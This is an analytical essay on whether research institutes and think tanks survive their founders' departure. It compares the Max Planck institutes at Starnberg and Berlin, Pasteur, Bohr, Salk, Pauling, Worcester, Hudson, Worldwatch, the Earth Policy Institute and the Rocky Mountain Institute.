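Before the Max Planck Society founded Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's institute at Starnberg, near Munich, he agreed that it might close when he retired. Weizsäcker was a physicist who had become a professor of philosophy, and in 1957 he had signed a declaration by German scientists against arming West Germany with nuclear weapons. In 1967 he proposed an institute to study how science and technology were affecting society. It was named the Max Planck Institute for the Study of the Living Conditions of the Scientific-Technical World. Its proposed subjects included weapons systems and arms limitation, world food supply, the effects of biology and medicine, and a possible world federation.

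The society's committees argued about the plan for a year. Critics found it vague and feared utopian thinking, while Werner Heisenberg, Weizsäcker's former teacher, lobbied for it. Nobody disputed Weizsäcker's standing, and the plan closely followed his interests. He dropped policy advice from the programme at the Senate's request, and the Senate approved the institute in November 1968. He was due to retire in about ten years and promised not to oppose closure if the work should not continue. But neither he nor the Senate set a date or said how anyone would decide whether to close the institute.

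The society appointed the philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas as second director in 1971. The staff soon split into two camps, one of natural scientists and economists and the other of philosophers and social scientists. They opposed each other in the institute's many democratic committees, which took up much of their time. In 1975 the society formally divided the institute. Weizsäcker's half covered the prevention of war, the economics of growth and development, and the foundations of quantum theory. Habermas's half covered crises in late capitalist societies, youth protest, and the development of moral judgement.

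The two directors asked that year for a third department, in international economics, with its own director. Their request started a four-year debate, much of it in the press, about what should become of the institute. A commission rejected the request in 1976, partly because a new appointment would have prejudged the decision about the institute's future. The commission saw no successor who could cover Weizsäcker's fields. In March 1979 the Senate voted almost unanimously to close Weizsäcker's half of the institute, turn the rest into an institute for social sciences and appoint the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf. Dahrendorf declined the appointment less than two months later.

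Habermas then proposed four departments, and the Senate confirmed the closure of Weizsäcker's half in March 1980. The institute had about 70 employees at the end of 1979, half of them scientists. The works council resisted the closure, and some of Weizsäcker's staff refused severance agreements. Habermas feared that if the society lost the legal dispute, he would have to employ them against his convictions. The University of Munich and the Bavarian government opposed giving him an honorary professorship, and Wolfgang Schluchter, whom he wanted for one of the departments, turned down the post. Habermas resigned on 7 April 1981.

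The psychologist Franz Weinert took charge of what was left of the institute and advised closing it. He thought it was "deeply damaged in its inner mentality" and could hardly recruit good scientists after so much bad publicity. The society closed it that year.

Weizsäcker's programme closed when he retired because nobody could take it over, a possibility he had accepted in 1968. Habermas was still working and wanted to continue. The loss of his half was unplanned and resulted from two refused appointments and a dispute over the staff of Weizsäcker's half, which had closed.

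The society handled a similar problem in Berlin at the same time, with a better result. The lawyer Hellmut Becker had founded its institute for educational research, and the committees had never imagined it without him. They began discussing his succession in 1975, five years before he retired, and concluded that they would not find anyone like him. They considered closing the institute but chose to reorganize it so thoroughly that they were in effect founding a new one. The psychologist Paul Baltes accepted the main post in 1980 and shifted the work towards human development across the life span, while two long-serving colleagues continued their own research. The institute still exists as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

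The committees considered both founders irreplaceable, so that cannot explain why the Berlin institute survived and the Starnberg one did not. Berlin had an agreed new subject and a candidate who accepted the job. Starnberg might also have survived if Dahrendorf had accepted, and two cases are too few to show whether planning or luck mattered more.

### Should an institute outlive its founder?

One argument for planning an institute's end is that it frees money and posts for new fields. The Max Planck Society's budget grew more slowly after the early 1970s, so new fields depended on posts that old ones gave up. An institute that continues after it runs out of new ideas keeps those posts. A planned ending also spares the board a search for someone just like the founder. It may open the subject to outsiders as well, since outsiders moved into life science fields after eminent researchers died.

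However, closing a group destroys working relationships that its members cannot take with them. A chemist and a statistician who have worked together for ten years may find good jobs in different cities, where neither can do the work they did jointly. A known closing date presumably also makes recruitment harder and encourages the best people to leave early, so the damage may begin while the founder is still there. Closure also threatens projects that take longer than any one career. The Göttingen historians took over *Germania Sacra*, a reference work on the German church, from a Kaiser Wilhelm institute that no longer existed. Without a successor organization, it might have stayed unfinished.

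Organizations also find it hard to end work that is going well. In 1974 the society created temporary project groups as an alternative to permanent institutes, but the first three all later became institutes, perhaps deservedly. The society planned to close the psycholinguist Willem Levelt's department in the Dutch city of Nijmegen when he retired in 2006, but the Dutch government paid for eight more years, and a new director took it over and changed its emphasis.

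The argument for planned endings is strongest when a parent body can reuse what the founder leaves behind. In Göttingen, the state of Lower Saxony paid for the institute's building, which remained available to the directors who followed Heimpel. The Max Planck Society has its own archive, where historians have used the Senate's minutes to reconstruct decisions made decades earlier. About 650 people work at its headquarters, according to the society's *The Secretary General*, and help the institutes with administration.

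The parent society can also protect staff, although this makes closure harder. In the 1970s its scientists usually had permanent contracts, which gave Weizsäcker's staff grounds to resist dismissal but made it harder to rebuild the institute. A 1985 law made fixed-term contracts easier to use. A department whose staff are on short contracts is easier to close, but closure harms them more, and they depend more on the director while the department is open.

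An independent nonprofit can choose to close when its founder leaves, as the American environmental analyst Lester Brown's institute did. But it has no parent organization to rehire its staff, keep its records or offer the post to someone with a new idea, and its donors may give their money to another cause. It also has to pay for its own closure. Renn's department stayed open for at least a year after he stopped leading it, so a founder who wants an orderly closure should probably set aside at least a year's salaries before announcing it.

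## Laboratories after their founders: Pasteur, Bohr, Salk, Pauling and Worcester

Four of the five laboratories discussed here had no parent body like the Max Planck Society to help them when their founders left: the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the Salk Institute and the Linus Pauling Institute of Science and Medicine in California, and the Worcester Foundation for Experimental Biology in Massachusetts. The fifth, Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, belonged to a university. The Pasteur, Bohr and Salk institutes continued, while universities absorbed the other two.

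These five cases contrast strongly and are well documented, but they are not a representative sample. Each founder was famous enough to attract biographers or archivists, so the cases can show how a laboratory survived its founder's departure, but not how often laboratories do.

### Paris after 1895

Louis Pasteur was 65 and in poor health when his institute opened in 1888, so other people ran much of it from the start. All five departments studied microbes, though their heads came from different sciences, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Pasteur Institute (1887- )*. Émile Duclaux, a chemist who had studied with Pasteur, ran the department of general microbiology and helped found the institute's journal. The French Academy of Sciences elected him in 1888 for research that had helped makers of silk, wine and especially cheese. When Pasteur died in 1895, Duclaux became director.

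The institute had depended on Pasteur for its first money. The Academy decided to found it on 1 March 1886, and an international subscription paid for the first building, as Boisvert recounts in *Cent ans d'Institut Pasteur (1888-1988)*. People gave because Pasteur had just introduced a vaccine against rabies. The building would remain after he died, and selling serums and vaccines soon brought in income that didn't depend on his appeal to the public. Horses at Garches, on an estate that the French state had granted to Pasteur, supplied serum for treating patients, a method that Émile Roux and Louis Martin introduced in 1894.

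According to Simonet's *Monsieur Roux, un bienfaiteur de l'humanité* (2020), Roux had helped Pasteur with the rabies vaccine, but his own greatest work was on diphtheria. He founded a hospital for infectious diseases beside the institute in 1900 and succeeded Duclaux as director in 1904. In the ten years after Pasteur's death, the institute therefore continued his work on microbes and extended it from preventing disease to treating patients.

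It is harder to show that the research stayed as good. Élie Metchnikoff, who headed another department, shared a Nobel Prize in 1908, but for a theory of immunity he had proposed before he came to Paris. The diphtheria serum dates from the last full year of Pasteur's life. Both show how strong the institute was when Pasteur died, which helps explain why it lasted, but they are weak evidence about what it achieved without him.

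Under Roux the institute came to depend on one person again. He ran it for 29 years, until he died in 1933, and for the last fifteen he lived in a room at the hospital. *The Pasteur Institute*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, describes him as a severe man who gave the place a slightly military hierarchy. He justified modest salaries by arguing that the honour of belonging to the House of Pasteur was beyond price. Max Weber expected followers to want regular incomes once a charismatic leader had gone, but Roux used Pasteur's prestige to keep incomes down.

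The Institut Pasteur's first succession worked because several people were ready to lead, but the institute then spent a generation under a man whom many staff must have found as hard to imagine replacing as Pasteur. A death notice quoted by the institute said that "his life contains the history of the Institut Pasteur".

### Copenhagen after 1962

Niels Bohr shaped his institute more completely than Pasteur shaped his. Until 1962 its history "can hardly be distinguished from a biography of Niels Bohr", according to the Niels Bohr Institute's *The establishment of an institute*. Bohr began lobbying for it soon after the University of Copenhagen made him a professor in 1916. The institute relied on him for its research direction, support and outside standing, and the informal atmosphere he encouraged drew young physicists from abroad.

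Bohr's institute had more secure funding. Bohr had started with a small office, a secretary and a mechanic, according to Europhysics News (1971). Supporters then collected funds to buy a site, the Danish government donated the building, and the brewery-funded Carlsberg Foundation made annual research grants. Bohr's fame no doubt helped to win this support, but neither the state nor the foundation was likely to disappear when he died. The host university also had professorships to fill, whoever the director was.

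Niels Bohr's son Aage took over, with a much better claim than the nephew whom Thomas Thomson had wanted to succeed him at Glasgow. In 1953 Aage and the American physicist Ben Mottelson had proposed the collective model of the nucleus, in which the particles move partly together, and it explained many puzzling experimental results. Aage became a professor in 1956, six years before his father's death. The family name may have helped him, but he would have been a strong candidate without it.

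Arkiv.dk, a Danish archive site, dates the start of Aage Bohr's directorship to 1962, after his father's death, while the American Institute of Physics' *Aage Bohr* gives 1963. Niels Bohr died in November, so both may be right. Both sources give 1970 as the year Aage Bohr gave up the post, so the institute had a second succession within eight years, this time with the outgoing director still alive and working.

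Ellis (1967) reported in *Bohr Institute Still Studies The Quantum and the Nucleus* that five years after Niels Bohr's death, the institute was bigger and its programme was "about the same". It had changed its name from the Institute for Theoretical Physics to the Niels Bohr Institute in 1965. Ellis explained that dropping "theoretical" implied no change, because the word had only ever meant basic as opposed to applied.

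The new director had helped to create the programme, so he probably had the authority to change it, but it stayed the same. He and Mottelson shared the 1975 Nobel Prize with James Rainwater, but for work from the early 1950s. The institute had also begun to expand soon after the war, according to the Niels Bohr Institute's *The postwar period*. Like the prizes in Paris, these successes began under the founder. There is good evidence that the handover was smooth, but little sign that it renewed the institute.

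### How Jonas Salk lost control

Jonas Salk lost control of his institute while he was still working there. His polio vaccine had made him famous in 1955, and he used that fame to plan a place where scientists and humanities scholars would work side by side.

At first, the institute's funding depended almost entirely on Salk. The March of Dimes, the charity that had funded his vaccine, provided $20 million in seed money, according to the Salk Institute's *Salk facts* (2017), and the city of San Diego gave the land. According to Valiunas's *Jonas Salk, the People's Scientist* (2018), Basil O'Connor, who ran the charity, agreed to help with construction only if the institute carried Salk's name, because he did not think he could raise the money otherwise. Salk found this unseemly, since scientific institutes were usually named after dead scientists, but he gave in.

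Salk was also superb at recruiting scientists whose reputations did not depend on his. He offered them freedom to study what they liked, with no teaching and no grant proposals to write. The virologist Renato Dulbecco left the California Institute of Technology to join him, and Francis Crick and the French biologist Jacques Monod became nonresident fellows, who advised the institute without moving there. According to the Salk Institute's *What's so special about Salk?*, the chemist Robert Holley joined in 1968 and the neuroscientist Roger Guillemin in 1970.

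The Salk Institute's fellows helped to run it before it had a building. According to the institute's minutes, Warren Weaver chaired a meeting in October 1962, although Salk was the director. The fellows considered staff benefits and laboratory plans, and told a colleague to study how the Rockefeller Institute organized its support services. At an earlier meeting they had advised Salk how long to hold a fellowship open for one candidate. They wanted links with universities, but stressed that none should be exclusive, including any with the University of California.

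Salk was a poor administrator. His biographer Charlotte Jacobs writes in the History News Network's *5 Things You May Not Know About Jonas Salk* that he left the institute close to bankruptcy, that a new president said he could raise more money with Salk dead than alive, and that the people for whom Salk had built the institute finally dismissed him. Valiunas tells a similar story but draws on her biography, so his account is not independent confirmation. Jacobs's account of Salk's failings is more believable because she is sympathetic to him, whereas Valiunas is scornful of his later writings.

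Frederic de Hoffmann, a physicist who had led the company General Atomics, joined the institute in 1970 and retired as its president in November 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GA Founder De Hoffmann Is Honored*. Salk kept a laboratory and the titles of founding director and resident fellow, according to doc.surf's *Salk Institute for Biological Studies*, which cites a 1980 newspaper report. In his seventies he was working on a vaccine to delay AIDS in people who already had the virus. Salk had not chosen his narrow role with little authority, but it was roughly the one that Bridgespan's survey favours for a founder who stays on.

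The institute's research did not obviously suffer. In 1979 Tony Hunter found a chemical switch that can turn cells cancerous, which led to a class of cancer drugs. In 1985 Ronald Evans identified a large family of hormone receptors, several of which are now targets for treatment. Dulbecco won a Nobel Prize in 1975 and Guillemin in 1977, but these are weaker evidence because both had begun the prize-winning work elsewhere.

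Salk's own mission fared worse. The humanities never became strong at the institute, and because he had promised the fellows freedom, he could not make them take part in his plan. In KPBS's *Jonas Salk's Life, Career Explored In New Biography*, Jacobs recalled that when somebody told Salk he must be thrilled with what the place had become, he answered that he was "only half happy". The institute survived and kept the quality of its research, but it lost the purpose that had distinguished it from other biology institutes.

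The institute had more trouble replacing de Hoffmann than replacing its founder. The seven years of failed searches that Bigelow described began when de Hoffmann retired. Dulbecco, by then in his seventies, served as president until 1992, according to the Salk Institute's *History of Salk*. His successor, Brian Henderson, a cancer researcher from Los Angeles, left after less than 20 months, and Crick then served an even shorter term.

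An institute can probably get through such a period more easily if its scientists bring in their own money. By 2009 most laboratories at the Salk Institute did, according to The Scientist's *Economy hits senior Salk prof*. One senior professor, Stephen Heinemann, had to ask the new president to fund his laboratory from the endowment, and expected to lose his job. The institute no longer relied on its founder to raise money, but it could no longer offer scientists the security he had used to recruit the first fellows.

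### Pauling's institute moves to Oregon

Linus Pauling's institute was short of money long before he left it. Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, wanted to study orthomolecular medicine, the attempt to secure good health through the best possible nutrition and supplements. Stanford University turned down his proposed programme, so in 1973 he founded an institute nearby with his former student Arthur Robinson and a third partner, Keene Dimick. The history in Oregon State University Libraries' *Linus Pauling Institute of Science and Medicine Records, 1901-2010* reports that the main grant agencies viewed the institute unfavourably. It relied on private donors, and at times on pay cuts and people's own money.

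Pauling's institute depended on him in all five ways, and he made this worse by falling out with Robinson, a colleague who might have succeeded him. In 1978 a Mayo Clinic trial found that vitamin C did nothing to stop cancer from progressing, contrary to what Pauling believed. The same year he fired Robinson after they disagreed about research methods, which led to a long and expensive lawsuit.

The institute lost two more senior people shortly before Pauling stepped back. Ewan Cameron, who had written a book with him on vitamin C and cancer, died in March 1991. Emile Zuckerkandl, the president, left in 1992 when the institute did not renew his contract, and set up his own institute in rented space in the same building. Meanwhile, Pauling had developed prostate cancer. By the end of 1991 the institute was hundreds of thousands of dollars in debt.

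Pauling resigned as leader on 23 July 1992, aged 91, and took the title of research director. His son Linus Pauling Jr. became chairman of the board, and Steve Lawson, who had joined as a research assistant in 1977, became executive officer. Neither had Aage Bohr's reputation as a research scientist. They worked on the debts and cut back research outside orthomolecular medicine, which tied the institute more closely to its founder's ideas.

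Pauling died on 19 August 1994, and many memorial donations followed. Earlier work by Richard Hicks, the former head of fundraising, brought in other large gifts. Together, these donations paid off the institute's debts and financed a move. The new president's remark about Salk would have been partly true here, at least for a while. But people make memorial gifts only once, and the institute still had no famous scientist to attract the next round of donations.

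The trustees used the money to negotiate a merger with Oregon State University, where Pauling had been an undergraduate. They gave the institute's cash to the university's foundation to endow a professorship for the director, and the state of Oregon matched it, according to the OSU Foundation's *Linus Pauling Institute Endowed Chair and Director*. The institute moved in 1996 as a new legal entity. The old entity existed only legally until 2003, while it settled its legal and financial affairs.

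Few of the staff went to Oregon. In an announcement, Oregon State University put the number of researchers working directly for the institute after the move at five, and the endowment at $3 million. After a long search, the university appointed Balz Frei of Boston University, an expert on antioxidants and heart disease. When he took over in 1997, the institute gained a director with his own scientific reputation and a secure post, which it had lacked before the move.

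When Frei retired nearly twenty years later, Oregon State University reported that the institute had grown from one principal investigator to 12, who had received more than $55 million from the NIH and other agencies, and that its endowment had quadrupled. The growth was slower than Lawson had hoped. At the time of the move, he thought the institute could have a core group of up to 25 scientists within ten years. The university also pays for the institute's buildings and overheads, according to the Linus Pauling Institute.

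The research questions changed too. Frei said he had wanted "to put science behind nutrition", which sounds like a criticism of some of the earlier work. The university's list of the institute's achievements under him includes evidence that vitamin C lowers high blood pressure, but nothing about vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. The institute still bears Pauling's name and studies nutrition and health, but his most famous medical claim is no longer central to its work.

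According to the university's own announcement, the Californian institute ranked among the top 20 independent American research institutions for the influence of its papers between 1980 and 1995, so it would be too simple to conclude that poor research became good once Pauling had gone. But the ranking was based on citations by other scientists, who also cite papers to dispute them. The later federal grants are a better sign of quality, because expert reviewers had to judge the proposals worth funding.

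### Worcester, thirty years on

Hudson Hoagland and Gregory Pincus founded the Worcester Foundation as an independent research centre in 1944. Pincus and Min Chueh Chang developed the combined contraceptive pill there, according to *Worcester Foundation for Biomedical Research* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy supporter of birth control, paid for much of the work. The foundation replaced "Experimental Biology" in its name with "Biomedical Research" before it lost its independence.

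The Worcester Foundation had two founders, so it was less vulnerable to the loss of either. Pincus died in 1967. Hoagland's son Mahlon directed the foundation from 1970 to 1985. Like Aage Bohr, another founder's son, he had already made his name in science. He was a biochemist who had helped discover transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins.

The University of Massachusetts Medical School absorbed the foundation in 1997. Thoru Pederson, its scientific director at the time, was still a professor at the school in 2014 (UMass Medical School, 2014). He was a cell biologist, so the foundation's leadership had moved away from the reproductive research that made it famous. The endowment has supported research by the medical school's faculty since the merger, and by 2014 had grown enough to pay for a new professorship. The foundation's board continued for about ten years after the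 merger. One trustee, a local lawyer, served for most of the 28 years from 1980.

The Worcester Foundation's end was orderly and came too late to blame on a founder's departure. A study that checked on laboratories twenty years after a founder's death would have counted it as a survivor, because it was still independent in 1987.

### What separated the survivors from the absorbed

| Laboratory and year the founder's leadership ended | Who paid afterwards | Who led next | What the founder kept | Staff and research questions | Independence |
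|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institut Pasteur, 1895 | Donors; sales of serums and vaccines | Duclaux, head of a department | His name on the institute | A hospital added; still microbes, with more on treatment | Kept |
| Bohr's institute, 1962 | Danish state; Carlsberg Foundation | Aage Bohr, already a professor | His name, added in 1965 | Larger; programme much the same | Never had it; part of a university throughout |
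| Salk Institute, by the 1970s | March of Dimes at first; later mostly scientists' own grants | De Hoffmann, a manager from outside | Laboratory, titles and name | Strong biology; humanities faded | Kept |
| Pauling's institute, 1992 | Private donors; after 1996 also the university and federal agencies | An administrator and Pauling's son; from 1997 Frei, from outside | Title of research director; name | Few staff moved; 12 research groups twenty years later; wider questions | Lost in 1996 |
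| Worcester Foundation, 1967 (death of Pincus) | Donors and grants | Mahlon Hoagland, a founder's son | Nothing, as Pincus died in post | Moved from reproduction towards cell biology | Lost in 1997 |

Before their founders gave up control, the institutes in Paris, Copenhagen and La Jolla all had senior scientists with their own reputations and funding that could continue without the founder. Pauling's institute had neither. Founder dependence could explain the difference between these four, but not the fate of the Worcester Foundation, which had an able successor and kept going for decades but still lost its independence.

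Bohr's institute in Copenhagen doesn't fit neatly either, because it was never independent. Pauling's institute is now in much the same position, as a university institute named after its founder and directed by a professor. The "survivor" and the "absorbed" institute differ largely in that Pauling's started out independent. Its scientists probably have more secure funding in Oregon than they ever had in California.

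A rival explanation is that American biomedical research money moved towards universities in the later twentieth century. A university can spread the cost of animal facilities and administration over many departments, and can keep paying a scientist who goes a year without a grant. Small independent laboratories cannot easily do this, whoever founded them. If this were the whole explanation, the Salk Institute should have gone the same way, since it worked in the same country and field, competed for the same federal grants, and had a growing University of California campus next door. But the institute began with $20 million and scientists who were unusually good at winning grants, so the shift could still have been decisive for weaker laboratories.

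The explanation works best for Worcester. The city had no medical school when Hoagland and Pincus started, but by 1997 it had a large one, now called UMass Chan Medical School. The school's timeline records its early growth, including a hospital and new departments of neurology and family medicine. A small foundation and a large medical school nearby in the same field had obvious reasons to combine, whether or not anyone still remembered the founders.

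The shift explains less about Pauling's institute, which had never had much federal money to lose. The agencies began to fund it generously after it joined a university, and they may have wanted it to have a university's backing. But the director and the research questions changed at about the same time, and the NIH budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, so many laboratories grew in those years.

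The poor reputation of Pauling's subject is a stronger rival explanation. An institute with one famous scientist and a respected programme might have attracted a successor in 1992 even if it had debts. The two explanations are hard to separate here, because the programme was unpopular with reviewers and only Pauling, who was convinced he was right, had the standing to change it. After he resigned, his son and Lawson focused the institute more narrowly on his ideas, presumably because donors gave money to support those ideas. The programme widened only after a university had taken over the institute and chosen its director.

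## Think tanks after their founders

Oregon State University had laboratories, students and administrators that Pauling's institute could use. A think tank, which studies public policy and tries to influence it, needs such a host less. It makes its arguments in books, reports and briefings, and its researchers need little more than salaries, data and an audience.

Laboratory staff often stay for a while after the director has gone because they need to finish an experiment, use shared equipment or supervise doctoral students. Think tank staff seldom have such ties and can take most of their work with them. A think tank's founder can also start again more easily than a biologist who would have to equip new laboratories. The environmental analyst Lester Brown, for example, handed over one institute in 2000 and founded another in 2001.

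Donors to a laboratory can ask other scientists whether its results hold up. A forecast about nuclear war or the world's food supply may take decades to test, so a think tank's donors have to rely more on their opinion of the forecaster. The delay also makes it harder to tell whether a think tank's research got better or worse after its founder left, and the best evidence is often what its rivals thought of the work.

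### The Hudson Institute after Herman Kahn

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research centre funded mainly by the US Air Force. He became famous with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which argued that people should analyse and plan for nuclear war as they do for other wars. In 1961 he and two colleagues founded the Hudson Institute in Croton-on-Hudson, New York.

Kahn chose staff by questioning them about subjects outside their training. William Schneider, who joined as an economist in 1968, recalled in Hudson Institute's *The Centenary of Herman Kahn* that Kahn wanted people "informed by their expertise, but not limited by it". One staff member, Frank Armbruster, was a former railway fireman who had written a thesis on the Trans-Siberian Railway and later wrote a book about American schools. Warsaw Pact troops were invading Czechoslovakia on the day Schneider arrived,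 and Kahn called the whole staff together to discuss it. Kahn also published a book on Vietnam in which staff members argued for different outcomes. Other people could continue this way of working without him if somebody paid them.

Kahn died suddenly in July 1983. The institute had no large endowment, and his reputation had attracted much of its funding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Think Tank in Corn Country*. Its finances were already in trouble, and some trustees wanted to close it. The chairman, an investor named Walter Stern, refused and later made a series of very large donations, according to Hudson Institute's *Eulogy for Walter P. Stern* (2022). The eulogy may exaggerate Stern's role, but the crisis was real. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1989 that the institute "nearly foundered" after Kahn's death.

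Kahn's successor, Thomas D. Bell Jr., had held senior posts in government and business. Under him the institute sold its estate of 22 acres and seven buildings and looked for a cheaper home with friendlier donors. It considered Phoenix, Austin and Columbus before moving to Indianapolis in 1984. Business leaders there liked its right-of-centre reputation, and the state paid $100,000 towards the move.

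The Lilly Endowment, a large foundation based in Indianapolis, gave the Hudson Institute $2.5 million over five years according to The Christian Science Monitor, or $1.5 million over three according to Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Hudson Institute*. Both figures work out at $500,000 a year, so the sources disagree only about how long the funding lasted. By 1989 the institute had 57 staff, 12 of them in Washington, and a budget of $5.5 million. Lilly's yearly contribution was equal to about 9% of that budget. It probably mattered most as a sign that somebody would support the institute without Kahn.

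The Monitor article gives no budget for Kahn's last years, so it does not show whether the institute had shrunk. Schneider said the staff had always been fairly small. Mitchell Daniels, the institute's president in 1989, admitted that being in Indianapolis made recruitment harder.

The institute's research changed more than its size did. It had begun to study domestic issues while Kahn was alive, because money for military research was falling, according to Hudson Institute's *History & Values*. After his death it did much more of this work. In *Workforce 2000* (1987), its best-known book of the period, two other researchers applied Kahn's habit of long-range forecasting to a new subject, the American labour force. Bruce MacLaury, president of the rival Brookings Institution, called it "a first-class job" and said he was jealous, which is fairly good evidence that the quality had held up.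 In the 1990s the institute worked on school reform and helped design a welfare programme in Wisconsin.

In 2004 the Hudson Institute's trustees decided to bring all staff together in Washington and concentrate on national security and foreign policy. Herbert London, then the president, explained in an announcement that the Indianapolis and Washington offices had developed different research agendas. A separate organization in Indianapolis took over the work on state policy. Kahn's original subject became the institute's main one again, about twenty years after his death.

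Hudson's politics under Kahn and today are harder to compare. Kenneth Weinstein, a former president, said at the centenary event that Kahn began as a Kennedy Democrat and did not think of himself as a conservative, though he came to distrust America's elites. Jewish Insider's *Hudson Institute names Joel Scanlon as new president and CEO* (2026) describes today's institute as conservative and close to the Republican Party's foreign policy hawks. The presidency has become an ordinary job. Scanlon was a longtime staff member, and neither he nor the outgoing president, John Walters, was a founder.

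The institute depended on Stern for much longer than on the Lilly grant. He chaired the board for more than three decades, and his daughter Sarah later took over. According to the eulogy, no one gave more money, and the institute became financially secure only in the decade before 2022. It survived Kahn's death partly because it came to rely on a patron, who didn't need Kahn's talents to keep it open.

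### Lester Brown's two institutes

Brown, an expert on agriculture and food supplies, founded the Worldwatch Institute in Washington in 1974. Its early backers included the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, according to EBSCO's *Worldwatch Institute Is Founded*. The institute's main publication was an annual report, *State of the World*.

In 2000 Brown, then 66, gave up the presidency and became chairman of the board. The handover was well prepared. Christopher Flavin, the senior vice president, took over, first as acting president. He had worked at Worldwatch since 1978, was its leading expert on renewable energy and had contributed to all 17 editions of *State of the World*, according to BuildingGreen's *Flavin Replaces Brown as President of Worldwatch* (2000). Ayres's *What's Afoot at Worldwatch* introduced readers to a group of authors who would carry out a "second generation" plan.

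BuildingGreen reported that Brown wanted to be less active, but in 2001 he founded the Earth Policy Institute, also in Washington. Its director of research, Janet Larsen, had worked at Worldwatch, according to Penguin Random House's *Lester R. Brown*. Both institutes wrote about the global environment for a general audience, and they presumably approached some of the same foundations. Brown may therefore have been competing with his own successor for donors and readers.

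Worldwatch continued under Flavin. Its staff list from January 2009 names more than 15 people, including three who worked on fundraising and three who produced the magazine. The institute had therefore set up regular posts for work that founders often do themselves. Common Dreams' *Worldwatch Institute* reports that the institute closed in 2017 after a final *State of the World*, but gives no reason.

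Those 17 years are too long for the disruption of a handover to explain the closure. Donors may have slowly lost interest in an institute without its famous founder. But by 2017 readers could also find much of its information free online, and many larger environmental groups were competing for money. The institute's accounts, broken down by donor, could help separate these explanations. If the donors of the 1990s left soon after Brown did, his departure would look more important than if they stayed until the 2010s.

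The Earth Policy Institute never had a second president. On 20 January 2015 its founder, Lester Brown, announced that he would step down and end its work that summer. He wrote that the institute had accomplished what it set out to do and that he no longer wanted the responsibility of managing an organization (Earth Policy Institute, 2015). It closed on 30 June, when he was 81. The staff had just over five months to find other jobs, and *Au Revoir & Thank You!* (Earth Policy Institute, 2015) reported that they were taking up posts where they could continue their work. Rutgers University, where Brown had studied, announced a reading room in his name.

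Brown's claim of success depends on how one reads the institute's purpose. According to Earth Policy Institute's *About EPI*, he founded it to provide a plan for a sustainable future, which he called Plan B, and a roadmap for getting there. He had published the plan, so in that sense the work was finished, although governments had not carried out the plan. A think tank founded to make one argument can reasonably close once it has made it, but it would be harder to decide when to close a laboratory founded to study cancer.

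Brown founded both Worldwatch and the Earth Policy Institute, and they covered much the same subject, so his fame and convictions can't explain why Worldwatch continued for 17 years without him in charge while the Earth Policy Institute closed at once. Worldwatch had an experienced deputy and an annual report that many people wrote, whereas the Earth Policy Institute was promoting Brown's own plan. His age may also have mattered. At 66 he had a reason to hand over Worldwatch, because he still wanted to write and run a smaller organization, but by 81 he wanted to stop managing altogether.

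### How the Rocky Mountain Institute grew

Amory Lovins, a physicist, co-founded the Rocky Mountain Institute in Colorado in 1982 to promote more efficient use of energy. In 2007 he stepped down as chief executive and became chairman and chief scientist (Griffith, 2007, *RMI Announces New CEO*). His successor, Michael Potts, had run a software company and sat on the institute's board since 2005. Potts knew the organization but was not a scientist who might compete with Lovins over research.

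Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI) appointed Jules Kortenhorst as chief executive in 2013. According to RMI, he joined a senior team that included former partners of the consulting firms McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. In December 2014 RMI announced a merger with Carbon War Room, a climate group founded by the businessman Richard Branson. Kortenhorst was to run the combined organization. Both groups favoured market-based solutions (Rocky Mountain Institute and Carbon War Room, 2014).

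| Date | Full-time staff | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 70 | |
| 2013–14 | about 80 | $18.3 million |
| December 2014, with Carbon War Room | more than 125 | |
| Year to June 2016 | | $29.5 million |
| Year to June 2020 | | $61.9 million |
| May 2022 | more than 500 (all staff) | |

BizWest's *Clean energy nonprofits to merge* (2014) gives the figures for 2013–14, and Trellis' *Rocky Mountain Institute merges with Carbon War Room* gives the size of the merged staff. The later revenues come from InfluenceWatch's *Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI)*, a profile on a site critical of the institute. RMI (2022) gave the latest staff number when Kortenhorst announced his departure.

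The merger accounts for only about 45 of the added jobs, and most of the growth came later. The institute can hardly have grown in the first six years after Lovins stepped back, unless it had far fewer than 70 people in 2007. Giving up the top job may have made room for professional managers, but that alone did not make the institute grow. Donors also became much more interested in climate change during Kortenhorst's nine years, so an institute already working on clean energy was well placed to expand under any competent leader.

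Lovins kept a role throughout most of this period. Helena's *Amory Lovins*, an undated profile from a time when the institute had about 200 people, lists him as a former chairman but still chief scientist. So he gave up management first, then the chair of the board, and kept the scientific post longest. His talent for attracting people was still useful to the institute in 2022, when Jon Creyts became chief executive. Creyts had first come across the institute as an engineering student in 1991, when Lovins lectured at his university, according to the University of Illinois' *Alumnus and climate leader named CEO of Rocky Mountain Institute* (2022).

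The research agenda survived in a broader form. The institute still works on how people produce and use energy, but under Kortenhorst it concentrated on replacing fossil fuels to limit climate change. The merger added expertise in aviation, shipping, trucking and islands. The institute's e-Lab programme brought electricity companies together with other businesses and officials to work on reforms. Former management consultants already knew how to run projects like these, so the institute could hire hundreds of people without having to find someone like Lovins.

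### Income, methods and time to prepare

A think tank's funding after its founder is gone seems to depend on whether the people who pay believe that somebody else can do the work. Contracts do not necessarily protect it better than donations from the founder's admirers. Hudson did government research under Kahn and still nearly closed. If a client mainly wants one person's opinion, a contract depends on that person as much as a donation from an admirer does. Donations need not depend on the founder either, since the Rocky Mountain Institute set fundraising records under a manager.

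There is more reason to expect a think tank to continue without its founder if others can learn the founder's method. Hudson's researchers could make long-range forecasts, Worldwatch's could write chapters of an annual survey, and the Rocky Mountain Institute's could advise electricity companies. These methods helped all three continue, although Worldwatch eventually closed.

Time to prepare mattered less than one might expect. Worldwatch closed in 2017 even though it had a successor with 22 years' experience. Hudson, which had no warning, is still open. It had assets to sell, a chairman willing to give money and a city that wanted it. Preparation would probably have eased Hudson's crisis, but the institute needed cash more urgently than a succession plan.

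### How these cases fit the statistical findings

Haveman and Khaire predicted that organizations with a strong ideology would suffer most when a founder left, although the labelling problem in their data leaves the result in doubt. The Earth Policy Institute fits the prediction best, since it had a strong cause and closed when its founder retired. But Brown chose to close it, and nobody tried to run it without him.

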